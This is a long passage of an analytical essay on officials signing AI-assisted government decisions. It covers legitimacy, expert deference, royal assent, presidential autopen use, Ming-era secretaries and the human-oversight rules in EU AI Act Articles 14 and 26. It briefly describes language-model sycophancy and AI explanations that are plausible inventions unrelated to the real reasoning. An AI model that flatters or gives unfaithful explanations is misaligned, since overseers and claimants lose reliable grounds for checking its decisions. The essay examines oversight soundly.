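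Ms Hall's own understanding matters little to this test, because publicity requires that the public can get at the reasons, and her signature is at best a sign that somebody has them. If she followed the system perfectly but the law forbade her to tell anyone, the decision would fail. It might pass even if she understood nothing, as long as the man, his lawyer and a tribunal could all obtain the facts and rules that produced the refusal and see how they fit together.

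*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies to Danaher that opacity makes government illegitimate not in itself but because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the duties that rulers owe the public. The paper adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense. That may count in favour of algorithms, but it weakens the case for having an official sign their decisions. A department that takes away the man's income owes him reasons, and Ms Hall acts for the department. On this reasoning, if she signs a refusal that nobody can explain, she helps to breach a duty that the software does not have, and her signature does not remedy the breach.

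### Knowing better than the official

Suppose the system is right more often than Ms Hall. Many people would then let it decide and treat her signature as a harmless formality. The political philosopher David Estlund examined a similar argument for *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know most. In Danaher's account, the premises are that there are right answers by which we can judge a government, and that some people are better than others at finding them. The conclusion is that decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the power.

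Estlund denies that superior knowledge entitles anyone to rule. A retired accountant may manage money far better than her neighbour, but this does not entitle her to take over his bank account. On Estlund's view, a government must justify its procedures to people with reasons they can grasp, and people may reasonably reject rulers whose claim to superior knowledge they cannot assess. The accountant's skill gives her neighbour a reason to ask for advice, and a system's knowledge gives a minister a reason to consult it, but the right to decide needs some other basis.

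Accuracy still matters a great deal to claimants. If officials decide 10% of cases wrongly and an AI system only 2%, the system would spare 80,000 people a wrong result over a million decisions. A government that kept using officials so that its decisions remained comprehensible would owe those people a very good justification.

Danaher argues against dismantling algorithmic systems, partly because they could help understaffed tax authorities find evasion, and partly because a well-designed system might avoid some of the prejudice of human officials. He cautions, though, that programmers can build prejudice into software. Although his first premise is that legitimate procedures *must* allow understanding, he ends by weighing understanding against accuracy and fairness. This is more plausible than an absolute requirement, but it weakens his conclusion, because an opaque system could then be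 legitimate on balance if it were enough of an improvement, and somebody accountable would have to decide how much improvement is enough.

The argument from accuracy also applies only where there is a right answer to measure against. A record of past predictions cannot establish that fifteen points is the right threshold.

### Ministers and their experts

The best reply to all these objections is that ministers already sign expert advice they do not understand. A minister approves a flood-defence plan without being able to check the hydrology, and nobody thinks the plan illegitimate for that reason. Judges do something similar. Caputo repeats a remark Justice John Paul Stevens made during the Supreme Court's deliberations in *Chevron*, a case that depended partly on emissions modelling: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." If legitimacy required the person in authority to follow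 the reasoning, much of modern government would have been illegitimate for a century.

Danaher answers that deference to experts is a compromise that we should probably give up if we could. He adds that data-mining widens the gap between ordinary citizens and those who control the data. But this doesn't show that an AI system differs from an expert in any way that matters. To judge whether it does, we have to look at what makes a minister's reliance on her hydrologist tolerable.

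As a safeguard, she can ask another hydrologist. If two experts with different training and different employers agree, she learns something even if she can't follow either of them. A ministry can likewise put the same question to two AI systems, and their agreement is useful if the systems are independent, but they may well not be. Schmitz and Bryson point out that a small number of global companies supply the general-purpose models on which many other systems depend. They also cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's concern that a public service full of systems with identical dispositions would lose the variety of moral outlook that its officials now bring to their work. A second system that only repeats the first one's opinion adds nothing, and the same problem arises when all a minister's advisers studied under the same professor.

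She can also question her expert. An AI system has clear advantages here, since it can answer a hundred questions in an evening at whatever level she needs. But its answers may be plausible inventions that have little to do with what produced the recommendation. Caputo lists this as one way his proposals could fail, but he notes that people are also unreliable when they explain their own reasoning. Psychologists have found that people often cannot say accurately what influenced their judgments. Investigators can at least run an AI system again with one fact in the file altered and see whether the result changes, whereas a hydrologist would remember the first interview.

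AI compares less well with human advisers when it comes to shared human reasons. A hydrologist writes in terms that other hydrologists know, so they can retrace her argument and find the weak step. If she recommends flooding farmland to save a town, the minister can argue with her about the farmers, because both of them understand what it is to lose a home. An AI system can produce a report in the same vocabulary. But when the underlying reasoning is so foreign that specialists cannot read it, as happened to the mathematician who tried to read OpenAI's proof on one of his favourite problems, the minister can no longer rely on other experts to check the advice and has only the system's record. That may be enough for forecasts that prove right or wrong within days, but a flood plan has to work for fifty years, and no system has a record that long.

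Finally, the minister can dismiss an adviser who misleads her, and voters can dismiss the minister. In practice, the department can switch off a program only if it can manage without it, which it can't if the experienced caseworkers have gone. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a provider could withdraw a system on which a government depends, or use that dependence to blackmail it.

A minister's ignorance of hydrology is tolerable because other people can check the hydrologist and tell the minister or the public what they find. A government could arrange similar checks on an AI system's factual advice, and signing off on that advice would then be roughly as legitimate as signing off on an expert's report. But Ms Hall has no second system to consult, no time to ask questions and no power to switch anything off, so the analogy with ministers offers very little support for what she does.

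### Officials who have something to lose

Schmitz and Bryson also argue that officials have to be human. They hold that a bureaucracy exists to carry out the laws that elected representatives pass and to look after the state's long-term ability to act for the public, which they call *stewardship*. Both purposes depend on *moral agency*, the capacity to bear responsibility for one's actions.

Legislators can rely on officials to carry out the law partly because officials want promotion, value their reputations and want to stay out of prison. Engineers can easily design software that responds to incentives, but they can just as easily remove the response or delete the memory of a penalty. Schmitz and Bryson therefore think it is a mistake to treat a program as accountable. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people have wrongly credited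 a machine with moral agency.

Stewardship depends on the differences between officials. No set of instructions covers every case, so officials have to interpret them, and their consciences differ. Some question an order or report wrongdoing. A uniform and efficient system would remove much of this friction. That is often an improvement, but it would also make it easier for an extremist government to carry out its programme. This is a strong argument for keeping people who can refuse, but it doesn't support keeping people who merely sign, since they neither correct mistakes nor resist orders.

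Schmitz and Bryson would allow governments to use AI where clear and just lines of human accountability remain, people can verify that the system works correctly, and neither purpose of the bureaucracy suffers. They are optimistic about verification. Without knowing how a system found the points on which two documents conflict, an official can check whether it marked them correctly. They think such checks will remain possible as long as laws and policy outcomes are in a form that humans can read.

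That inference is doubtful. The official can easily check a comparison of two documents because she can read both. She can also read a refusal letter, but reading it does not tell her whether the man can work. More capable systems will probably produce more results that are easy to read but very hard to verify, such as a two-page summary of a tax model with ten thousand assumptions. Schmitz and Bryson's own rule is that it is not legitimate to credit or blame people for outputs they cannot verify as correct or wrong, at least within a range of certainty specified in advance. A department might meet this rule for benefits decisions by having doctors examine a sample of claimants and calculating the error rate. It is hard to see what the sample would be for a tax reform that a country will try only once.

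### Making decisions easier to examine

Caputo answers the opacity objection by arguing that human government is already hard to understand and that AI could make it easier. His history begins in 1887, when Congress created a federal commission to regulate the railways because the problems had become too complex for legislators and judges. Expertise made government more capable but harder for outsiders to supervise. Courts could not tell whether an agency's science was right, so they checked its procedure, asking whether it had kept a record and answered its critics.

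The procedures themselves then became a burden. A recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Citizens are formally entitled to find out why the number changed, but they have little hope of doing so. Comparing AI decisions with transparent human ones is therefore a mistake, at least for technical rules.

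Caputo suggests that courts and legislators could use AI to question such a record directly, for instance by asking which assumptions drive an estimate of costs. Claimants could benefit too. Instead of a form letter, the man might receive a letter listing the jobs he could still do and the evidence he would need for an appeal. Correction could also work better, because a correction to a shared system affects every later case. When a court overturns one official's decision, thousands of other officials may carry on as before.

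To make this trustworthy, Caputo would require agencies to keep a dossier on each important system. It would record the system's purpose, test results and later changes, whether a human reviews every output, and whether reviewers actually use their discretion. An update that materially altered outcomes would count as a change in the rule. Courts would practise what he calls "deference to audit", presuming that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if independent auditors had tested the system to a set standard. The signatory's understanding would therefore matter much less than the auditors'. Claimants could still point to particular flaws.

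Two of Danaher's earlier objections apply here. If citizens must trust a few auditors who understand the system, rule by experts has replaced rule by algorithms. And if people rely on AI assistants to explain official decisions, they depend on whoever builds the assistants, and may defer to them as well. He cited human-computer chess teams in which strong players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI assistance makes reviewers better at catching errors. Caputo himself warns that an agency could tune its explanations to favour its own proposals. He would require it to present credible alternatives and let an independent body check samples. A court would be even better protected if it had its own tools.

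Caputo's most serious warning is about "values laundering", in which an AI system makes a political choice look like a technical finding. He distinguishes mass decisions under fairly fixed rules, such as disability claims, from technical rule-making and from conflicts of values on which reasonable people disagree. He expects AI to help most with mass decisions. In conflicts of values, he says, it should only set out the choices and their consequences, because technical skill cannot supply democratic approval.

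The division is not clean, because Ms Hall's cases are mass decisions but the fifteen-point threshold that determines them is a choice about values. A system might recommend fifteen because that number best reproduces past awards, and a minister who signs the recommendation as a technical matter presents earlier officials' value judgments as technical findings. Caputo would make the agency state on the record how it set such numbers and which errors it was willing to tolerate. Suppose the minister reads that raising the threshold from twelve points to fifteen would mean refusing 40,000 more people, of whom about 3,000 could not work. She can understand that without knowing anything about neural networks, and she can defend it in parliament or decline to sign.

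### What each side needs to be true

The pure authorisation view is right only if people are not owed reasons once they know that the proper person signed. Democracies generally act otherwise, since they require their agencies to give reasons and let courts examine those reasons. A more modest version, which is easier to defend, holds that approval without full understanding is legitimate if the signatory can tell that the decision is within her powers, has a real opportunity to refuse it, and answers to someone voters can remove.

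Danaher's pessimism is justified if nobody can explain the systems that perform best and governments come to depend on them anyway. Engineers might prove him wrong by building systems that are both accurate and open to criticism. A legislature could also accept somewhat worse results in order to get reasons it can examine, just as courts accept worse results when they exclude reliable evidence that the police obtained unlawfully.

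Caputo says his proposal works only if the cost of overseeing AI systems grows more slowly than their complexity. If the two rise in step, he concedes, the dossier becomes one more layer of paperwork. The explanations must also match what the systems actually do, which auditors can partly test. If the man's letter says that he lost his benefit because he can sit for an hour, they can change the hour to ten minutes in a copy of his file and run the system again. If the score stays the same and no other finding explains it, the letter Ms Hall signed did not give him the real reason.

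## Historical precedents for a signature without power

A British bill becomes law only when the monarch assents to it, and no monarch has refused since 1708. Britain has therefore had something close to ceremonial sign-off at the top of its government for three centuries, without obvious harm. Some Chinese emperors also kept the last word on every decision, but they lost much of their control over the state. The two histories differ mainly in who held the power that the signatory had lost, and in whether anyone could take it away from them.

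### Royal assent

The usual terms for this come from Walter Bagehot's *The English Constitution* (1867). Bagehot, a journalist, divided the constitution into *dignified* parts, which "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and *efficient* parts, which do the governing. The Queen was the most important dignified part. The efficient part was the Cabinet, a committee of ministers who ran the departments and led the majority in Parliament.

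Royal assent became automatic, although nobody abolished the monarch's power to refuse it. In 1708 Queen Anne refused a bill to arm a militia in Scotland, but she did so on her ministers' advice. Ministers later came to depend more on a majority in the House of Commons than on royal favour. If a monarch had vetoed a bill they wanted, the ministers would have resigned, and nobody else could have persuaded the Commons to vote for taxes. By Bagehot's time the veto had fallen so far out of use that he said the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her.

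Bagehot thought the monarch kept the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. These rights depend on access and experience rather than a veto, and he expected a sensible king to gain experience during a long reign that few ministers could match. Such a king could tell a new prime minister that an earlier government had tried the same scheme and why it failed. These conversations are private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often a warning has changed anything.

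The monarch's signature now has little to do with the content of a UK law. The *Royal Assent Act 1967* does not require the monarch to have read the bill. The monarch signs letters patent, a formal document under the Great Seal, "with Her Majesty's own hand", and the Speaker of each House can then notify the members.

The signature still gives the bill legal effect. Members of Parliament examine the text, ministers and their majority decide whether it passes, and ministers answer for it. Belgium's constitution of 1831 declared the king inviolable and provided that none of his acts could take effect until a minister countersigned it and so took responsibility for it. Parliament can question that minister and bring down the government, and voters can remove the majority.

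Constitutional monarchies protected a powerless king from blame and had someone with power sign beside him. Ms Hall has the least power of the officials in the benefits office, but she signs alone and takes the blame. Under the Belgian rule, whoever set the fifteen-point threshold would also have to sign the refusal letter.

### Two monarchs who would not sign

At the end of March 1990, the Belgian parliament passed a bill that legalised abortion under certain conditions. King Baudouin, a devout Roman Catholic, refused to sign it. Jean-Luc Dehaene, who later became prime minister, recalled in VRT NWS's *Boudewijn, the king who followed his heart* that the refusal took everyone by surprise. The bill was already politically awkward because members of parliament had introduced it, not the government, and *Twintig jaar politieke strijd rond de abortuswetgeving in België (1970-1990)* (Witte, 1990)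 notes that its majority cut across the governing coalition.

In 1990, Belgium's cabinet declared King Baudouin unable to reign so that he could avoid signing an abortion law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian King Abdicates for Day to Avoid Signing Abortion Law*. The constitution provided this procedure for kings who really could not reign, and Belgium had last used it in 1940, when the German army captured Baudouin's father. The ministers took over the king's powers and put the law into force themselves. Parliament restored him about 36 hours later, with no votes against and 93 of the 338 members present abstaining. The Los Angeles Times' *Belgian King Back on Throne but Future Remains in Doubt* reported calls to reduce his privileges.

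The ministers had treated the man's refusal to sign as an inability to sign. His refusal delayed the law by a few days at most. It kept his name off the law and made his objection public, which evidently mattered to him. But a person may be free to refuse without having the power to stop anything, as Ms Hall is if her manager can pass the file to someone else.

Baudouin's nephew, Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg, lost his role in approving laws after he said in December 2008 that he would not approve a bill to legalise euthanasia. The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, also opposed the bill but thought that parliament should have the last word, according to AgenSIR's *Constitutional crisis due to the Grand-Duke’s veto to euthanasia*. Under Article 34 of the constitution, the Grand Duke *sanctioned* laws (approved them) and *promulgated* them (formally proclaimed them so that they took effect).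 Parliament voted by 56 to 0, with one abstention, to leave him only the second task, according to JURIST's *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch’s legislative role* (2008). Euthanasia became lawful in April 2009.

The Record's *Duke pays price of opposing euthanasia* asked whether Henri's stand had been worth losing a prerogative for himself and his successors, and argued that a monarch's conscience is a public good. The argument has some merit. If people take a signature as a sign of approval, a monarch who cannot refuse lends his good name to laws he detests. Luxembourg addressed this by changing what the signature meant. The Grand Duke now certifies that parliament has passed a law, which he can do truthfully whatever he thinks of it.

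A benefits department could make the same change. Ms Hall might sign only to confirm that the system had processed the claim and that the letter matched its result. She could do that honestly in twenty seconds. The department would then have to say who had decided the claim, which it can currently avoid because of her signature.

Sweden abolished the king's signature on laws altogether, although no royal refusal had prompted the change. Under the Instrument of Government that parliament adopted in 1974, the government promulgates laws without the king's signature, and he remains head of state. This did not weaken Swedish law, because parliament and ministers were already checking the laws, deciding on them and answering for them.

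### The president's autopen

The British monarch must sign by hand but decides nothing. American law is nearly the opposite for the president, who must make the decision but need not sign by hand. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that a president who has decided to approve a bill may tell a subordinate to affix his signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. The opinion relied on old English cases, including one from 1701 in which Chief Justice Holt held that a man could authorise someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in his name, with the same effect as if he had done it himself. But the Office stressed that it was not suggesting the president could delegate the decision to approve.

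Signing by autopen is convenient when a president is abroad and a law is about to lapse. Barack Obama did this in December 2013 to extend a ban on plastic guns. A White House reporter quoted by Blackman (2013) counted it as the fourth time Obama had used the autopen in more than 700 bill signings. With so few autopen signatures, it is easy to connect each one to a decision.

Joe Biden's acts of clemency were much harder to connect in this way because there were so many. In the closing months of his presidency, he pardoned large groups of people or shortened their sentences, and an autopen signed many of the documents. He told the New York Times in July 2025 that he had made every decision. But he and his aides also said that he had not approved each person in the large categories, according to Axios' *Biden defends frequent autopen use at end of term* (2025). He had discussed the criteria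 at length and approved them. His staff then applied them, as the Washington Examiner's *Biden's staff approved mass last-minute pardons with autopen* describes. When the lists changed, the staff did not ask him to sign each revised version but waited and ran the final one through the autopen, which they saw as routine, according to the New York Times as quoted in a hostile Washington Times editorial (2025).

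This was goal-level sign-off, but the paperwork looked like affirmative approval. Biden could fairly say he had decided who should receive clemency if he meant that he had decided the rule. But a signed warrant with a prisoner's name on it suggests that the president considered that prisoner's case. The 2005 opinion does not settle the matter because it concerns bills, which a president approves one at a time.

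Donald Trump called Biden's autopen pardons void and in June 2025 ordered an investigation, alleging that aides had used the autopen to hide Biden's cognitive decline. Biden called such claims ridiculous and false. In March 2026, accounts of the investigation conflicted. CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cited a source who said that prosecutors had dropped the case because they never found a "legal hook". *Justice Department autopen investigation isn’t over yet, official says* (Rabinowitz and Reid, 2026) cited a senior Justice Department official who said that it was continuing and that its targets were aides, not Biden. Even this official accepted that a president may use an autopen for pardons. According to Fox News' *DOJ continues Biden autopen probe*, the dispute was over whether Biden had personally approved each name. A House committee complained that it could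 find no records from the time confirming that he had ordered the pardons of his relatives.

The argument over Biden's signatures began with a machine but soon turned, rightly, to records, since a handwritten signature would have proved only that he had held a pen. Fortune (2025) reported that when the Justice Department posted several of Trump's pardons with identical signatures in November 2025, the White House told reporters he had signed each one by hand. Even if he did, the signatures would not show whether he had read the pardons.

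Many of Biden's commutations also bypassed the Office of the Pardon Attorney, which normally examines applications. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reports internal emails in which officials struggled to interpret and correct some of the grants. The trouble came from skipping the usual check before the signature, not from the autopen, and a president signing by hand at the same speed would probably have made the same mistakes. Biden's imminent departure from office further weakened accountability, because voters could no longer remove him.

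### The emperor's secretaries

Biden's critics feared that aides had acted without the president. A ruler can also approve everything personally and still not govern, if other people arrange what he will approve. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) finds this pattern in Chinese imperial history and expects AI systems to reproduce it. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern by handling information. The emperors kept their *auctoritas* but gradually lost *potestas*. In Niu's three cases, courtiers controlled what the emperor heard, when he heard it, and what he was asked to sign.

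In the third century BC, Zhao Gao, chancellor to the Second Emperor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some kept silent, some said it was a horse to please Zhao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later had the last group prosecuted. The emperor could see the deer for himself, but the officials had learned that they could be prosecuted for contradicting the chancellor, so from then on the emperor could not expect to hear the truth about things he couldn't see.

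The second case comes from the Tang dynasty. After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, emperors needed to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, and they turned to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers and came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. They seldom needed to forge anything, because they could influence his decisions through the order of the reports. If a report of famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, he could not have considered the famine when he made the decision.

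Niu's closest parallel to modern sign-off is the Ming court. In 1380 the dynasty's founder abolished the office of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. No one person could answer all the documents from the provinces, so a group of secretaries, known as the Cabinet, began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could use the vermilion brush, with which he approved the draft or wrote his own. He could approve a draft with a stroke, but to reject it he had to study the problem and write a new answer. The official history of the dynasty records that "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

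Ms Hall's half-page summaries combine the Tang and Ming problems, since the same software selects what she sees and drafts her decision. Niu's modern parallel for the deer is *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users because their training rewarded answers that people liked. This comparison is looser, since Zhao's officials knew the truth and were afraid to say it. Niu also observes that an official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong takes the full blame, while one who follows it can point to its reliability. This fits the story better, because officials who expect such blame have a reason to approve what they believe is wrong, as Zhao's officials did when they called the deer a horse.

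Niu chose these cases because each isolates one mechanism, so they don't show how often emperors lost control in this way. Some emperors resisted, including those of the Qing, the dynasty that succeeded the Ming. They had selected officials send them sealed reports that bypassed the regular secretaries, which gave them a second source to compare with the drafts. This suggests that a ruler can avoid this loss of control if he sets up another channel and has time to read the reports.

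### Quiet governments and safe ones

Niu also looks for the pattern in modern data. If digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them, countries with more services online should have fewer recorded AI failures, even if just as many occur. He follows ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. He counts a country as having a failure in a given year if the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from press reports, lists any incident for it. He measures digital administration with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1. He compares each country with itself over time and uses the previous year's index score.

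| Outcome | Estimated effect of the index | Standard error | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident recorded that year | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 country-years, 10 countries |
| The same outcome, in a logit model | −6.337 (log-odds) | 3.190 | 48 country-years, 6 countries |
| Incidents per million people (logged) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 country-years, 10 countries |

The first estimate is that a country whose index rises by 0.1 becomes about ten percentage points less likely to have any recorded incident the next year. This result is weak because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the uncertainty is about half the size of the effect. The logit result is significant at the usual 5% level, but that model can use only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others. The estimated effect on the incident rate is not distinguishable from zero.

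Niu interprets the two results together as a sign of quieter government, not safer government, because digital services seem to affect whether anything surfaces but not how much surfaces once something does. He describes the rate as conditional on an incident having been recorded. But that estimate uses all 80 country-years, and the logit model shows that some of them had no incident, so the estimate appears to include the years without one. This makes the contrast between the two results harder to interpret.

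Recorded incidents would be a poor measure even in a larger study. A department that prevents errors and a department that hides them both produce a clean record, as Niu acknowledges, and his data cannot rule out that digital governments are safer. The database also includes failures by private companies, such as car makers, which have little to do with how a ministry handles complaints. And a yes-or-no measure counts a country with one incident the same as a country with fifty. Niu points out that Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal both harmed people for a long time in highly digital states before the public took much notice. These cases show that a clean record can hide serious harm, but they don't show that it usually does. In a better test, independent auditors would recheck a random sample of decisions, count the errors and see what share of them became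 public.

Niu proposes four remedies:

- Systems should log what they retrieved and then left out, with a standard reason for each omission. Ms Hall could then see that the software had dropped the doctor's letter to save space.
- High-stakes approvals should include a forced pause in which the official has to request more evidence or write down her reasons.
- People who are not responsible for improving a system's scores should have the power to block its release, and should be able to show occasions when they used it.
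- Every recommendation should come with a case against it, and the record should show how the official chose between them.

The log of omissions is the most useful of these, because even a careful official cannot tell on her own what has been left out of a file. But all four take time, and an official with twenty seconds for a file will not read a list of forty excluded documents. A case against the refusal also adds little if the model that recommended the refusal wrote it.

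### Who takes the minister's place

Like a British king giving assent, a Ming emperor with his brush rarely did anything but approve what other people had prepared. But British ministers face an opposition, a press and voters who can find out how a policy is working without relying on the ministers' account. A Ming grand secretary answered only to the emperor, who learned about his empire largely through the secretaries. The emperor could dismiss any of them, but he had little independent evidence for deciding whom to dismiss.

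A ceremonial signature, then, did little harm where the people with real power could be removed and those who could remove them had their own sources of information. An AI system that in effect makes the decisions cannot be held accountable as a minister can, because it has no office to lose, and voters cannot dismiss its supplier. The minister who approved the system could plausibly be held accountable instead, as long as she can change its rules or replace it and parliament can learn how it performs.

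If instead the department can neither alter the system nor manage without it, the minister becomes, like the king, a dignified part of the constitution, but without his immunity from blame. Voters may remove her after a scandal, but her successor will sign for the same system. If the system also writes the minister's briefings and compiles the statistics that parliament receives, voters are in much the same position as the Ming emperor. They can still dismiss people, but they would be judging the system on evidence it produced.

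Some people would still keep a human signature as a reserve power for emergencies. Defenders of royal assent make a similar case. A monarch who never blocks ordinary laws might still refuse a bill that cancelled elections, and that possibility may discourage anyone from proposing one. No British monarch has refused assent in three centuries, but this doesn't show that the deterrent works, because there would also be no refusals if monarchs didn't dare to use the power. The cases of Baudouin and Henri are discouraging. Belgium's parliament got round Baudouin within days, and Luxembourg's took away Henri's power of assent within months. But both monarchs were resisting laws that an elected majority wanted. A monarch who defended elections would have a much better claim to public support, so neither case shows what would happen to him.

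For a reserve power over an AI system to be usable, its holder would need information that didn't come from the system, staff who could keep paying claimants while it was off, and protection from dismissal for using the power in good faith. These weaken if nobody uses them, especially the staff's ability to do the work by hand. A department could maintain them by regularly switching the system off for a day and deciding claims without it. If it is unwilling to do that, it would do better to follow Sweden and replace Ms Hall's signature on the letter with the name of the person who can change the system.

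## What the law requires of the human overseer

The benefits department could replace Ms Hall's signature with the name of someone who can change the system, but only if the law allows it. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. It does not require anyone to sign each decision. EU data protection law restricts decisions in which no human took a real part, so a claimant can lose some of his rights because an official signed the decision.

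### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Most of the Act's duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its maker intends it for one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as the administration of justice. The company that supplies a system is its *provider*, and the organisation that uses it is the *deployer*. If Ms Hall's department is in the EU and its scoring system counts as high-risk, the software company is the provider and the department is the deployer.

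The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design a system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This work falls to engineers, long before an official sees a file. If Ms Hall's screen showed only a score and an "approve" button, the provider would have to explain how she could oversee the system effectively.

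Under the second paragraph, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This covers only checking, one of the four functions of a signature, and leaves the other three to other laws.

Under the third paragraph, oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. It might lock the "approve" button until Ms Hall has opened the file, or tell the department to have officials read a sample of complete files. The provider chooses the measures in both cases, although the department knows far more about its claimants and workload.

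The fourth paragraph lists five things that a system's overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

| What the overseer must be able to do | An example from the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Ms Hall knows how often the summaries omit a doctor's letter |
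| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she is inclined to trust a score |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that twelve points is not a 12% chance of being unfit for work |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can award the benefit despite a low score |
| Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Someone can switch off the scoring while payments continue |

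The last two are powers, roughly a veto and the authority to stop the system. But the provider only has to *enable* people to use them, and nothing in the paragraph requires anyone to look at a particular case. Article 14 would not obviously forbid a department from letting the system send out refusals by itself while a trained official watched and could step in. A signature on every letter would not satisfy the article if the officials who signed could not interpret the scores.

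The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the article's only requirement for affirmative approval. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police may therefore be exempt, even though their mistakes can lead to an arrest.

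### The department's own duties

A separate provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the department, as deployer, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These words come close to ruling out ceremonial sign-off, since an official needs competence to examine a decision and authority to refuse it, but they do not mention time. A claimant's lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time to read a file, but the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A regulator or court will have to decide whether twenty seconds per file breaks the law.

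Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that EU law says too little about the quality of oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, tries to fill some of this gap in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which says that organisations should give reviewers sufficient time. The document expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it is not binding. The time needed depends on the task. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence.

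The EDPS also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from the researcher Sarah Sterz and her colleagues. The operator must have a way to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, and *agency*, meaning she can override the system when appropriate. She must also have *fitting intentions*, meaning she is trying to make the decisions fair. Article 14 has no equivalent to this last condition. Ms Hall could have all five abilities in the table and still approve every refusal because her managers reward speed. The EDPS therefore places much of the responsibility on the organisation, which sets the targets and decides whether officials suffer for disagreeing with the machine.

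The EDPS (2026) offered more practical advice in a checklist issued in May. It says that high-risk processing needs formal, robust and fail-safe oversight, and that every organisation should define and document its oversight arrangements and support them with training and technical safeguards. The checklist is for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper recommends it to companies too. Many organisations seem to need this advice. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that have to document their human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Such a chart doesn't show whether the person assigned to oversee a system has ever been able to overrule it.

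Article 26 has other provisions that may help claimants more than the one on oversight. A department must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If it has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. This duty to exercise stop authority belongs to the department, not to Ms Hall. The department must also keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. In the example of the man with the spinal injury, the department found its mistake after a year. If it had kept the logs for only six months, and no other law required longer, they would no longer have existed by then.

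### Later dates for much the same text

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, now apply from these dates:

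- 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas that Annex III lists
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates

The legislators explained that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were all late. The standards matter a great deal because Article 14 is worded so generally. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, a technical specification officially recognised by the EU, is presumed to have complied with the law. The people who write the standard may therefore have more influence than the legislature over what appears on Ms Hall's screen. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is to have standards and other support ready "in due time". Everyone had expected them to be ready in time for the first deadline too.

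The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The European Commission's copy marks every amended passage, and there are no marks in that article. But for AI in regulated products, the Commission may now limit the application of Article 14 and several other requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The legislators also relaxed the duty to train staff about AI. Employers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Ms Hall would still need "the necessary competence" to oversee a high-risk system, so the change probably matters more for officials who use other systems.

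### When a human's part is real

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a disability benefit has such effects. But if Ms Hall takes a real part in the refusal, it is not solely automated, and Article 22 does not apply.

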